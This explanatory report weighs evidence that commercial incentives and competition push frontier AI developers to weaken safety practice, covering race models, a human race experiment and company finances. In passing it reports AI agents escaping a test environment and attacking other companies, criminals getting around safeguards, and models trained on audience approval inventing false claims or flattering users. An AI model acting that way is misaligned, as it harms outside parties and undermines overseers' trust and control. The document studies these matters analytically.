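# Is the AI industry heading toward harmful outcomes? The evidence on commercial incentives, competition and safety practice

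## What is claimed, and what would support it

The most capable AI systems come from a few companies that compete for customers, investors and staff. Critics, some of the companies' employees and some of their leaders say that this competition, and the money behind it, pulls AI development away from what is safe and beneficial. Others answer that safety practice is improving, that markets reward it, or that the warnings are a form of advertising. People on every side tend to argue about several questions at once, which is one reason the dispute makes little progress.

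A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) compete with them, as do DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France. Some of these firms offer *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars and reports that the cost of training such models has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020.

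### From training to release

To build a new model, staff first collect text, images and other material, clean it, and filter out some of the harmful content. In *pre-training*, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not been trained to behave in a particular way. In *post-training*, developers shape its behaviour by rewarding outputs that people prefer or answers that a computer can verify as correct. They alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specification. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and tools that let it browse the web or operate a computer.

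At this point the company can use the model in its own work, before or without releasing it publicly. This is called *internal deployment*, and outsiders know little about it. If the company releases the model, it either sells access to it on servers the company controls or publishes the weights, which it can never recall. It usually publishes a *system card* at the same time, reporting the model's tests, risks and protections. Monitoring and updates continue while the model is in use.

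Safety work happens at every stage of this process. Evaluators measure whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, and *red teams* act as attackers and look for ways around the safeguards. This work takes time and staff, and the company largely decides how much of each to commit. It could test for a week or for three months, and could start before or after its own engineers begin using the model. If commercial pressure affects safety work, it would show in choices like these.

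A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Its core is a set of if-then promises tied to *capability thresholds*, the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger protections are due. For instance, a company may promise that if tests show a model could meaningfully help a novice create and use a biological weapon, it will tighten its security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. The most demanding promise is a *pause commitment*, which is a promise to stop training or release if the required protections are not in place. Among the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI's called for halting further development at its "critical" level until safeguards met the standard, and Meta's called for stopping development at its own "critical" level.

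These policies have had some effect. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, so they added stronger protections as a precaution. But the company that sets the threshold usually also runs the test and interprets the result. There is no standard outside audit, and most of these practices remain voluntary, although the European Union and California have begun to turn some into law.

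### A chain of four links

The charge against the industry is really four claims, each resting on the one before:

1. Incentives reward speed.
2. Competition strengthens those incentives.
3. Safety practice weakens as a result.
4. Harm follows.

The easiest claim to believe is that AI companies gain financially from moving fast. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars. They need steadily better models to justify those valuations. Mills also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the world will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, an investment that companies will need to earn back.

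Haste often harms people outside the transaction between a developer and its customer. Economists call this kind of harm an *externality*. When someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images of a woman without her consent, she bears the damage rather than the developer or its customer. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses, even a monopoly, will therefore spend less on prevention than would be best for everyone.

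Competition adds to the pressure, because a firm that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. In a *race to the bottom*, rivals each cut safety effort because the others do, and all end up with less of it than they would prefer. This can happen even if every company sincerely wants everyone to be careful, so the good intentions of a company's leaders are weak evidence against the claim that such a race is under way.

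Some AI company leaders agree that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. He proposed *pacing*, or deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models are developed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees entirely about the problem and objects only to Amodei's being the one to prescribe the solution, since his company is winning the race he describes. Within days, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had also said that development needs to slow. But Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of them could in theory have slowed at any time, and that their proposals depend on the others, and to an extent on government, acting too. Their statements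 are consistent with companies being caught in a race to the bottom, but also with companies wanting credit for caution without giving anything up.

Competition can also weaken safety practice when companies decide whether to release a model based on its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what rivals' models already create. This standard makes sense because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is free to download. But if every company uses it, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and total risk can rise substantially through increases that each look small.

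According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers behind the AI Safety Index, a report card from the Future of Life Institute, found that four leading developers had weakened or eliminated earlier pause commitments. A weaker promise doesn't by itself show that safety practice has weakened. A company can drop a commitment from its policy and go on testing as before, or test less without changing the policy.

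Whether weaker safety practice leads to harm is a further question. A company under pressure might drop a test that never caught anything, and a careful company might still cause a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues, for catastrophic risks, that support for one step in a causal pathway does not automatically support the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links has an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. At those odds, someone who finds every step likely should still think the full claim somewhat less likely than not. The claim that competition has weakened safety practice, whether or not harm follows, needs only three links and has a probability of about 51%.

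### What the other side says

One reply is that safety practice has been improving. Frontier developers began publishing safety frameworks only in 2023, and 12 companies issued or updated one in 2025. Bengio and colleagues also found that attacks on models' safeguards were succeeding less often, though still at a fairly high rate. On this view, a company that drops a pledge is revising a set of rules that is still growing. But the number of frameworks is a poor measure of protection, and Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that the common safety measures work over the long term.

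A bolder reply is that market pressure improves safety. In a *race to the top*, rivals copy one another's better safety practices because customers, recruits or the public reward them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest account of the mechanism. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. The account is plausible, but Amodei has an obvious stake in it and does not list the practices that spread this way. He also calls the race to the bottom "very real" and presents the race to the top as a counterweight.

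Economic theory offers this side partial support. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing firms that build products on one provider's AI model. Competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but the provider could underinvest because it did not receive the full value of the safety it created. Frontier developers are mostly in the provider's position, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result applies better to a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice than to a model that could help someone build a weapon. President Trump and others cite another incentive for safety, the prospect of civil or criminal liability for unsafe products. Liability works as an incentive only if courts can trace a harm to a developer's choices, and it remains uncertain whether they can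 do so for AI.

The most cynical reply is that the warnings themselves are commercial. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three versions of this view and argues against them all: that talk of danger advertises how powerful the product is, that it distracts from present harms, and that it prepares the ground for *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that suit a few large firms and shut out the rest. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside present dangers such as military use (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). The timing also invites suspicion, because the big American developers have raised the alarm while low-priced open-weight models from China are reducing their market lead. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker,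 2026) treats this coincidence as a reason to ask who writes the rules. *GT Economic Investigates* (Global Times, 2026) goes further and calls market dominance the "ulterior motive", though Global Times, as a Chinese state newspaper, also has a side in that contest.

Alexander answers that experts with no tie to the companies are just as worried, and that Amodei was discussing the destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This refutes the idea that executives invented the fear to sell software. It is a weaker answer to the charge of regulatory capture, since a person can sincerely believe in a danger and also favour the remedy that happens to suit their company.

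The cynical view is a poor argument against the four-link claim because it assumes that commercial motives govern what these companies do, which is most of what the first two links assert. Global Times supports the cynical view by noting that the firms calling for a slowdown are speeding up their work on computing power and new models and their preparations to sell shares. A critic who fully believed the safety warnings would cite the same facts.

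### Four tests for a warning sign

Most of the evidence in this debate consists of warning signs, such as a resignation, a deleted promise, or a model that broke out of its test environment. Four questions help to sort them.

1. Did it happen?
2. Is it part of a trend, against a fair baseline?
3. Did competition cause it?
4. Does it raise the chance or the severity of harm?

In *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, the philosopher Jason Millar (2026) recounts six events between July and September 2026. OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked another AI firm, Hugging Face. An Anthropic researcher quit over safety, and two days later Anthropic described how criminals and others had got around its safeguards. Amodei then published the essay on pacing. OpenAI disclosed further breaches, and Google disclosed that its Gemini models had hacked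 three companies.

The events on Millar's list are real, so it passes the first test, but it is weaker evidence of a trend. Google's intrusions took place in May and came to light in September, so the list partly reflects when companies chose to disclose incidents. A burst of disclosures could mean more accidents or more candour. The resignation and the essay are judgements about the danger, not new instances of it. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he fears what a more capable group of agents with the same disposition would do. The list is a good reason to worry about AI safety but a much weaker reason to blame competition, because a laboratory with no rivals could also have built a leaky test environment.

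Warning signs most often fail the test of causation, because changes in a company's safety practice can have many causes other than competition. A company may abandon a rule because it proved unworkable, because the company replaced it with a better one, or because a government pressured the company. Stronger evidence would be a policy in which the company names rivals as the reason, a promise that holds only while competitors keep a similar one, or documents and testimony from the people who made the decision.

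It is hard to choose a fair baseline for judging safety practice because the models it must control keep changing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the leading AI firms. A developer's testing may well look better than it did four years ago, but it may be less adequate relative to what the models can do.

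Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap, G = C(AI) − C(control), where C(AI) is what AI systems can do that matters and C(control) is society's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens even while control improves. In a hypothetical example, a safeguard stops 90 of every 100 dangerous requests one year, and each of the ten that get through can do one unit of damage. The next year it stops 95, but a more capable model can do four units of damage with each of the remaining five, so the total potential damage doubles from 10 units to 20.

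One limit of the formula is that neither term has an agreed unit. Sienicki and Sienicki add that control may still be adequate when the gap widens, since safeguards may have had margin to spare, and that a constant gap may have been unsafe from the start. So "practice has improved" and "practice is falling behind" can both be true of the same company in the same year, and anyone who asserts either should state the baseline they are using.

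Companies' promises are also an imperfect baseline for judging their conduct. A pledge to stop at a distant threshold is easy to make and keep because it doesn't constrain the company until its models approach that threshold. The company also first learns at that point whether it set the threshold sensibly. If it then withdraws the pledge, it could be acting as critics predict or honestly correcting a mistake.

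### How far one sign should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, handles this kind of ambiguity well. In its simplest form,

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

An example with invented numbers shows how much a dropped pause commitment, such as Anthropic's, could support the four-link claim. Someone starts by giving the claim a 50% chance, which is odds of 1 to 1. They think a company had a 40% chance of dropping the commitment if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, because companies also drop promises for innocent reasons. The withdrawal is twice as likely if the claim is true, so the odds become 2 to 1 and their belief rises to 67%, which is a real change but well short of proof. The size of the change depends on the ratio of those two chances. A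 reader who thinks an honest correction is just as likely as a surrender to competition would use a ratio of one and stay at 50%.

If five news outlets report the withdrawal, the belief should stay at 67%. Once the company has dropped the promise, journalists will write about it whether the cause was competition or good sense, so each report is equally likely either way and has a ratio of one. Doubling the odds for each report would wrongly give 32 to 1, or 97%. The reports can remove doubt that the withdrawal happened, which helps with only the first of the four tests.

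It is easy to mistake two reports of the same study for separate evidence. In July 2026, Axios and NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) both reported that AI companies had retreated from their safety commitments. Both were covering the same AI Safety Index, so together they provided one panel's assessment, which was only as good as the panel's reading of the companies' policies.

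When several companies drop similar promises, their decisions are separate but not independent. If one firm's retreat led the others to follow, that is evidence of a race to the bottom. But they may all have found that the thresholds were impossible to measure, which would explain the whole pattern without competition. Counting the companies cannot distinguish these explanations, but the reasons they gave and the order in which they moved might.

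The same arithmetic applies to evidence against the four-link claim. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. If such a pause is half as likely when the claim is true as when it is false (again an invented figure), the reader's probability that the claim is true should fall from 67% back to 50%.

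## What economic models and experiments say about competition and safety

Whether competition makes companies less careful depends on the economic model. In some models, rivals cut their precautions until disaster is likely. In others, they spend more on safety than they would if they could collude. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about who pays for harm, what buyers can see and how much the winner takes.

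### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

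A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, meaning the teams' hostility toward each other. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, measures how much skill matters. When μ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety.

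The model's prediction is its *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is an added disaster risk of ε, which matters only if the team was going to win anyway. With n identical teams the chance of that is 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

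s = μ / (en), up to a maximum of 1.

In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, but still gains as much from cutting corners on safety. Greater hostility between teams also raises the danger because it makes winning more valuable.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it can maintain safety only in proportion to its lead over the runner-up (s = lead/e). The table gives the probability of disaster under these formulas in a few simple cases.

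| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Racing makes both teams worse off. In the first row, neither team knows its own or the other's capability. Each has a one-in-two chance of winning, and the winner has a one-in-two chance of success, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. It would be 0.5 if both kept a promise of complete safety, but neither team can do better by being careful alone.

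Two of these effects have exceptions. Risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but when hostility and μ are low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, as the third row shows. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams take chances on safety and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

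Nobody has measured e or μ for the AI industry, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for identifying what would make a race dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies it to companies and gives two reasons a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster: being first may not be a very large advantage, or a disaster may threaten the wider economy, which the firm cares about. Either would lower e. A company that expected the first mover to take everything would behave as if e were close to 1, even if it was wrong.

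### Races in which the rivals can stop

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and decide when to stop developing their technology. Each firm's technology advances at a constant speed until the firm stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both firms have stopped, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. After that, the risk is gone and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

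In the model, each firm compares the rate at which further development would raise its profits with the rate at which it would risk disaster. If another year would raise profits by 20% and carry a 5% chance of disaster (invented figures), the firm continues. It stops when the gain has fallen to the size of the risk. A monopolist would make the same comparison, so some of the danger would exist without competition. Fudenberg and Koh prove that competing firms develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than where a firm would stop even if it believed, too optimistically, that its rival was about to stop. In some markets these two limits are the same, so competition adds no risk.

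This fairly mild result requires each firm to see immediately when the other stops. A firm at the upper limit can then stop, knowing that its rival will notice and do the same. If detection is slow enough, the firm can't count on this, and both may race until disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even where both would have preferred to stop at the start. Faster detection can also backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

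Information raises the danger in one model and usually lowers it in the other because companies learn different things in each. In the first, a company learns that its rival is close behind, which gives it a reason to hurry. In the second, it learns that its rival has stopped, which gives it a reason to stop too. What frontier developers disclose is close to the worst combination, because they publish test scores with nearly every release but say much less about what they are training.

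In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models a race between two players to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Tan finds a "suicide region" in which both players race even though each expects a net loss. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains why. The leader and the follower face the same expected loss if the AI turns out to be misaligned, so that loss doesn't affect a player's choice between leading and following. Suppose that leading is worth 10, following is worth 2, and both players face an expected loss of 15 whether they lead or follow. Leading yields −5 and following yields −13, so each player races, although both would do better if neither did. Players in Tan's model can't choose how much safety research to do, because both learn to make AI safe at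 the same fixed rate.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the premise that racing is a player's best choice whatever its rival does. It argues that racing increases several risks, that advocates may overestimate the benefits, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If one side's restraint also makes the other more likely to hold back, it reduces the danger to both, and each player has to count that reduction when deciding whether to race. The players then have a coordination problem, which is easier to solve because neither wants to race once it is confident that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh reach the same conclusion for cases where the risk is high relative to the profit from going further.

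### Races in which players copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Moniz Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that earn more than their own rather than work out an equilibrium. Reaching supremacy in some area of AI takes W rounds of development. A careful player gives up some payoff for safety and advances one step per round. A careless player keeps that payoff and moves faster, but bears the risk of a setback. When W is small, the prize is close and counts for more relative to what players earn along the way.

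Han later helped turn this model into a game for human players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), two players choose between Safe and Unsafe in every round. Safe moves a player 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Two Safe players earn 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

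The player who has gone further at the end wins 100 units, and the players split the prize if they tie. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

The 100-unit prize is much larger than what players earn from the rounds themselves. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe finish with 9 + 50 = 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player earns 10.4 units from the rounds and wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% version, that player's chance of a setback is only 0.9 × 1/9, or 10%, so they can expect about 99 units, while their careful rival gets 8.6. In the 10% version, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 units each, slightly more than two who always choose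 Safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han then let four strategies compete in a simulated population: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When players reliably switched to whichever strategy earned more, always Unsafe did best in the 10% version, the copying strategy that opened with Unsafe did best in the 60% version, and the one that opened with Safe did best in the 90% version. So even in a race with a dominant prize, safer behavior can spread if a careless winner is likely enough to lose everything. In this model, only the winner bears the damage from its carelessness, which is seldom true of a company that releases a dangerous product.

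### A market in which safety pays

In Tsoy's model, companies earn money from ordinary sales rather than competing for a single prize. A provider decides how much safety training to give its AI model, then bargains with several firms over the fee for using it. The firms can add their own safety training before competing for customers. More training means fewer accidents, each of which costs the firm involved money through a penalty or a damaged reputation.

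A firm that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when they move from one firm to another. This is why competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. A competing firm's stake in lower accident costs exceeds the industry's by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

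where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and γ = 0.5, the factor is 3.5/1.5, or 2.33. If doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents, the amount of safety training rises with the square root of this factor. Each product then gets about 1.53 times as much as would be best for the industry's profits.

That is only partly reassuring, because joint profit is a low standard. If the benefit to consumers also counts, the same five firms invest too little, and even this broader standard leaves out the harm that accidents do to people. More competitors also leave each firm with less profit to protect. Under the same assumptions, going from two firms to five raises the excess over the joint-profit level from 15% to 53% but lowers the safety training behind each product by 17%, at least until the provider's own training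 takes over. Competing firms are more careful than a cartel of the same size would be, but adding competitors does not necessarily make them safer.

The provider earns money from its safety work only through the fee that firms pay for access. If the fee is a subscription and bargaining power is equal, the provider receives half of what that work is worth to those firms. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately.

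Frontier developers mostly act as providers, so the most relevant case is competition between providers, which Tsoy only sketches. If competing providers' customers find it hard to switch, fees fall but safety investment stays the same. If firms can use a free open-weight model instead, the total investment behind each product is generally lower, because no provider is paying for safety training that every firm shares. Tsoy's model therefore gives little support to the idea that competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google makes their models safer.

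### What reverses the result

The race models and Tsoy's market model lead to different conclusions because the companies in them face different incentives. An example with invented figures shows how easily the conclusion can be reversed. In it, a company can spend $4 million on extra tests that would reduce the expected damage from its new model by $10 million.

If the company would have to pay for all the damage, the tests save it $10 million and cost $4 million, so it runs them. If it would have to pay for only a fifth, the tests save it just $2 million, so it skips them.

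The firms in Tsoy's model look careful partly because accidents cost them money. In the example where doubling the data halves accident costs, a firm that bore only a quarter of those costs would do half as much safety training. Splitting an existing liability between the provider and its customers doesn't change investment in the model, because the provider passes its share on through higher fees. New liability increases investment if training can prevent most of the harm. If training can't, new liability can reduce investment, because the added cost lowers the profits that made the investment worthwhile.

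However, making the company bear the harm isn't always enough to make it careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winning team gets nothing if a disaster happens, but teams still cut corners on safety to win.

Now suppose the company pays for only a fifth of the damage, but buyers can see how well it has tested its model. Some buyers switch to it from less careful rivals, bringing in $3 million of profit. This makes the tests worth $5 million to the company, so it again chooses to run them.

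Tsoy's model assumes that people notice an accident and blame the right firm, since otherwise the accident wouldn't damage that firm's reputation. Customers will probably notice a chatbot's bad legal advice. But a company that buys a model to write software has no easy way to tell whether the model would also help a stranger make a weapon, and it has little reason to pay more for one that wouldn't. When buyers can't judge safety, a careful company has higher costs that it can't recover through higher prices or more sales.

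Finally, suppose that the tests take two months, and the delay lowers the company's chance of winning a $100 million market by five percentage points. That raises the tests' expected cost by $5 million to $9 million, which exceeds their $5 million benefit, so the company skips them. The larger the prize for being first, the less the other two considerations matter. Tsoy's model leaves out this problem because access to AI never lets one firm drive the others out of the market, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume that the problem dominates.

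Frontier developers fall somewhere between these two cases. Several sell similar products at the same time, which could not happen in a winner-takes-all race, and business customers can notice and punish everyday failures. Market pressure is therefore most likely to improve safety where a model's mistakes hurt the paying customer, and least likely to help with the rare, severe harms to outsiders that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

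### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested whether people race as the models predict. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company competing with another for technological supremacy, and the 100-unit prize was worth £2.

Two of their predictions failed. They had registered in advance that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the share of Unsafe choices was 56% in both versions. They had also expected a person's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

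The share was higher, at 64%, in the 10% version, which the researchers added after seeing how people had played the other two. But that version had different players, recruited later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The differences between the versions were no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for nationality and other personal traits.

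In unplanned analyses, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, as they would in a two-person race to the bottom. In one analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. The planned version of the analysis found a weaker link, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

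The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and this association was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting these associations as causal.

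The simulated population reproduced the broad pattern of choices, but only when copying was close to random. At the best-fitting setting, a simulated player who sees another strategy earning 50 units more has a 62% chance of adopting it, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The players' behaviour was therefore much noisier than the ranking of strategies implies.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about the AI industry is that every participant competed against a rival for the prize, so it cannot show how much competition adds to carelessness. It also leaves out harm to third parties, and its players were strangers making quick choices for a few pounds, with no staff, regulators or reputation to consider. It offers modest evidence that people respond to a rival's carelessness by being careless themselves, even when they could lose their own money by doing so.

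### Language models trained to please an audience

Competition could also make AI systems less honest, even if nobody at a company decides to cut safety work. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task used about 1,000 real examples for training and another 1,000 for testing.

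For each example, a model wrote two competing messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who gave their thoughts on the messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winners. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the trained models' messages for false or harmful content. The table shows how often it found such content before and after training with text feedback.

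| Type of content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

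Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which was not in the product description. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from the reported 78 to 80.

El and Zou's headline figures are relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the rates in their table. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, and Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29%. The abstract also appears to combine results from different models. It pairs a 4.9% gain in votes, which matches Llama's result, with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, which matches Qwen's.

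The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the audience's life stories with demographic details such as age, education and income, misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18% and 19% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

It is also unclear whether the models had to be dishonest to succeed. Training made Qwen's sales pitches more misleading but hardly more persuasive, as the trained model beat the original in only 50.5% of comparisons. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so their results don't show how much of the change came from competing for approval and how much from the extra training.

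Real people found the trained Llama model's sales pitches more convincing in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This supports using a simulated audience to measure persuasion, but it does not show how customers would react if they discovered that the case described as silicone was made of something else. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which could reduce the effect.

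The experiment applies to markets where buyers reward what they can see and can't check the rest. It applies most directly to a shop, a political campaign or an influencer that tunes a model on its audience's reactions. Frontier developers face a similar temptation when they train on users' approval, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o showed in 2025, but they also run tests and filters that El and Zou's small models lacked. For example, when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's system rejected the election material, but they found no comparable barrier to training a model for sales or social media engagement.

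## How revenue, investors and government customers shape the companies' incentives

In the economic models, companies become less careful as the prize for being first grows and as delay gets more expensive. Real companies' accounts and contracts give some idea of the size of the prize and the cost of delay. They can show that a company had a reason to hurry or to drop a restriction. Showing that this reason changed what the company did is harder, because it requires identifying a specific decision and finding evidence of what the company would otherwise have done.

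### What the companies earn, spend and owe

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Anthropic started lower but has overtaken OpenAI. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*.

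The table compares Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. The Anthropic results come from its filings, which Nolan (2026) summarised in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The OpenAI results come from press reports, which Dina (2026) brought together in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*. Estimates of OpenAI's spending commitments range from $750 billion through 2030, in Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), to $1.15 trillion, in Morningstar's *OpenAI missed multiple revenue targets*.

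| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September | $0.6 billion | about $13.5 billion |
| Value | about $1.4 trillion on the stock market | $1.25 trillion sought from private investors |
| Spending commitments | about $895 billion | $750 billion to $1.15 trillion |

OpenAI depends on outside money. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It is trying to raise $20 billion, which would last a little over five months at this year's rate. Dina adds that OpenAI has given investors more time to decide and has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue to triple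 next year.

The press has reported OpenAI's 2025 loss as both $21 billion and $38.5 billion. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*, reported the larger figure from audited accounts, along with spending of $34 billion. Spending minus revenue gives $21 billion, so the rest of the larger figure must come from charges outside the company's operations. The smaller figure better reflects the pressure those operations put on the company.

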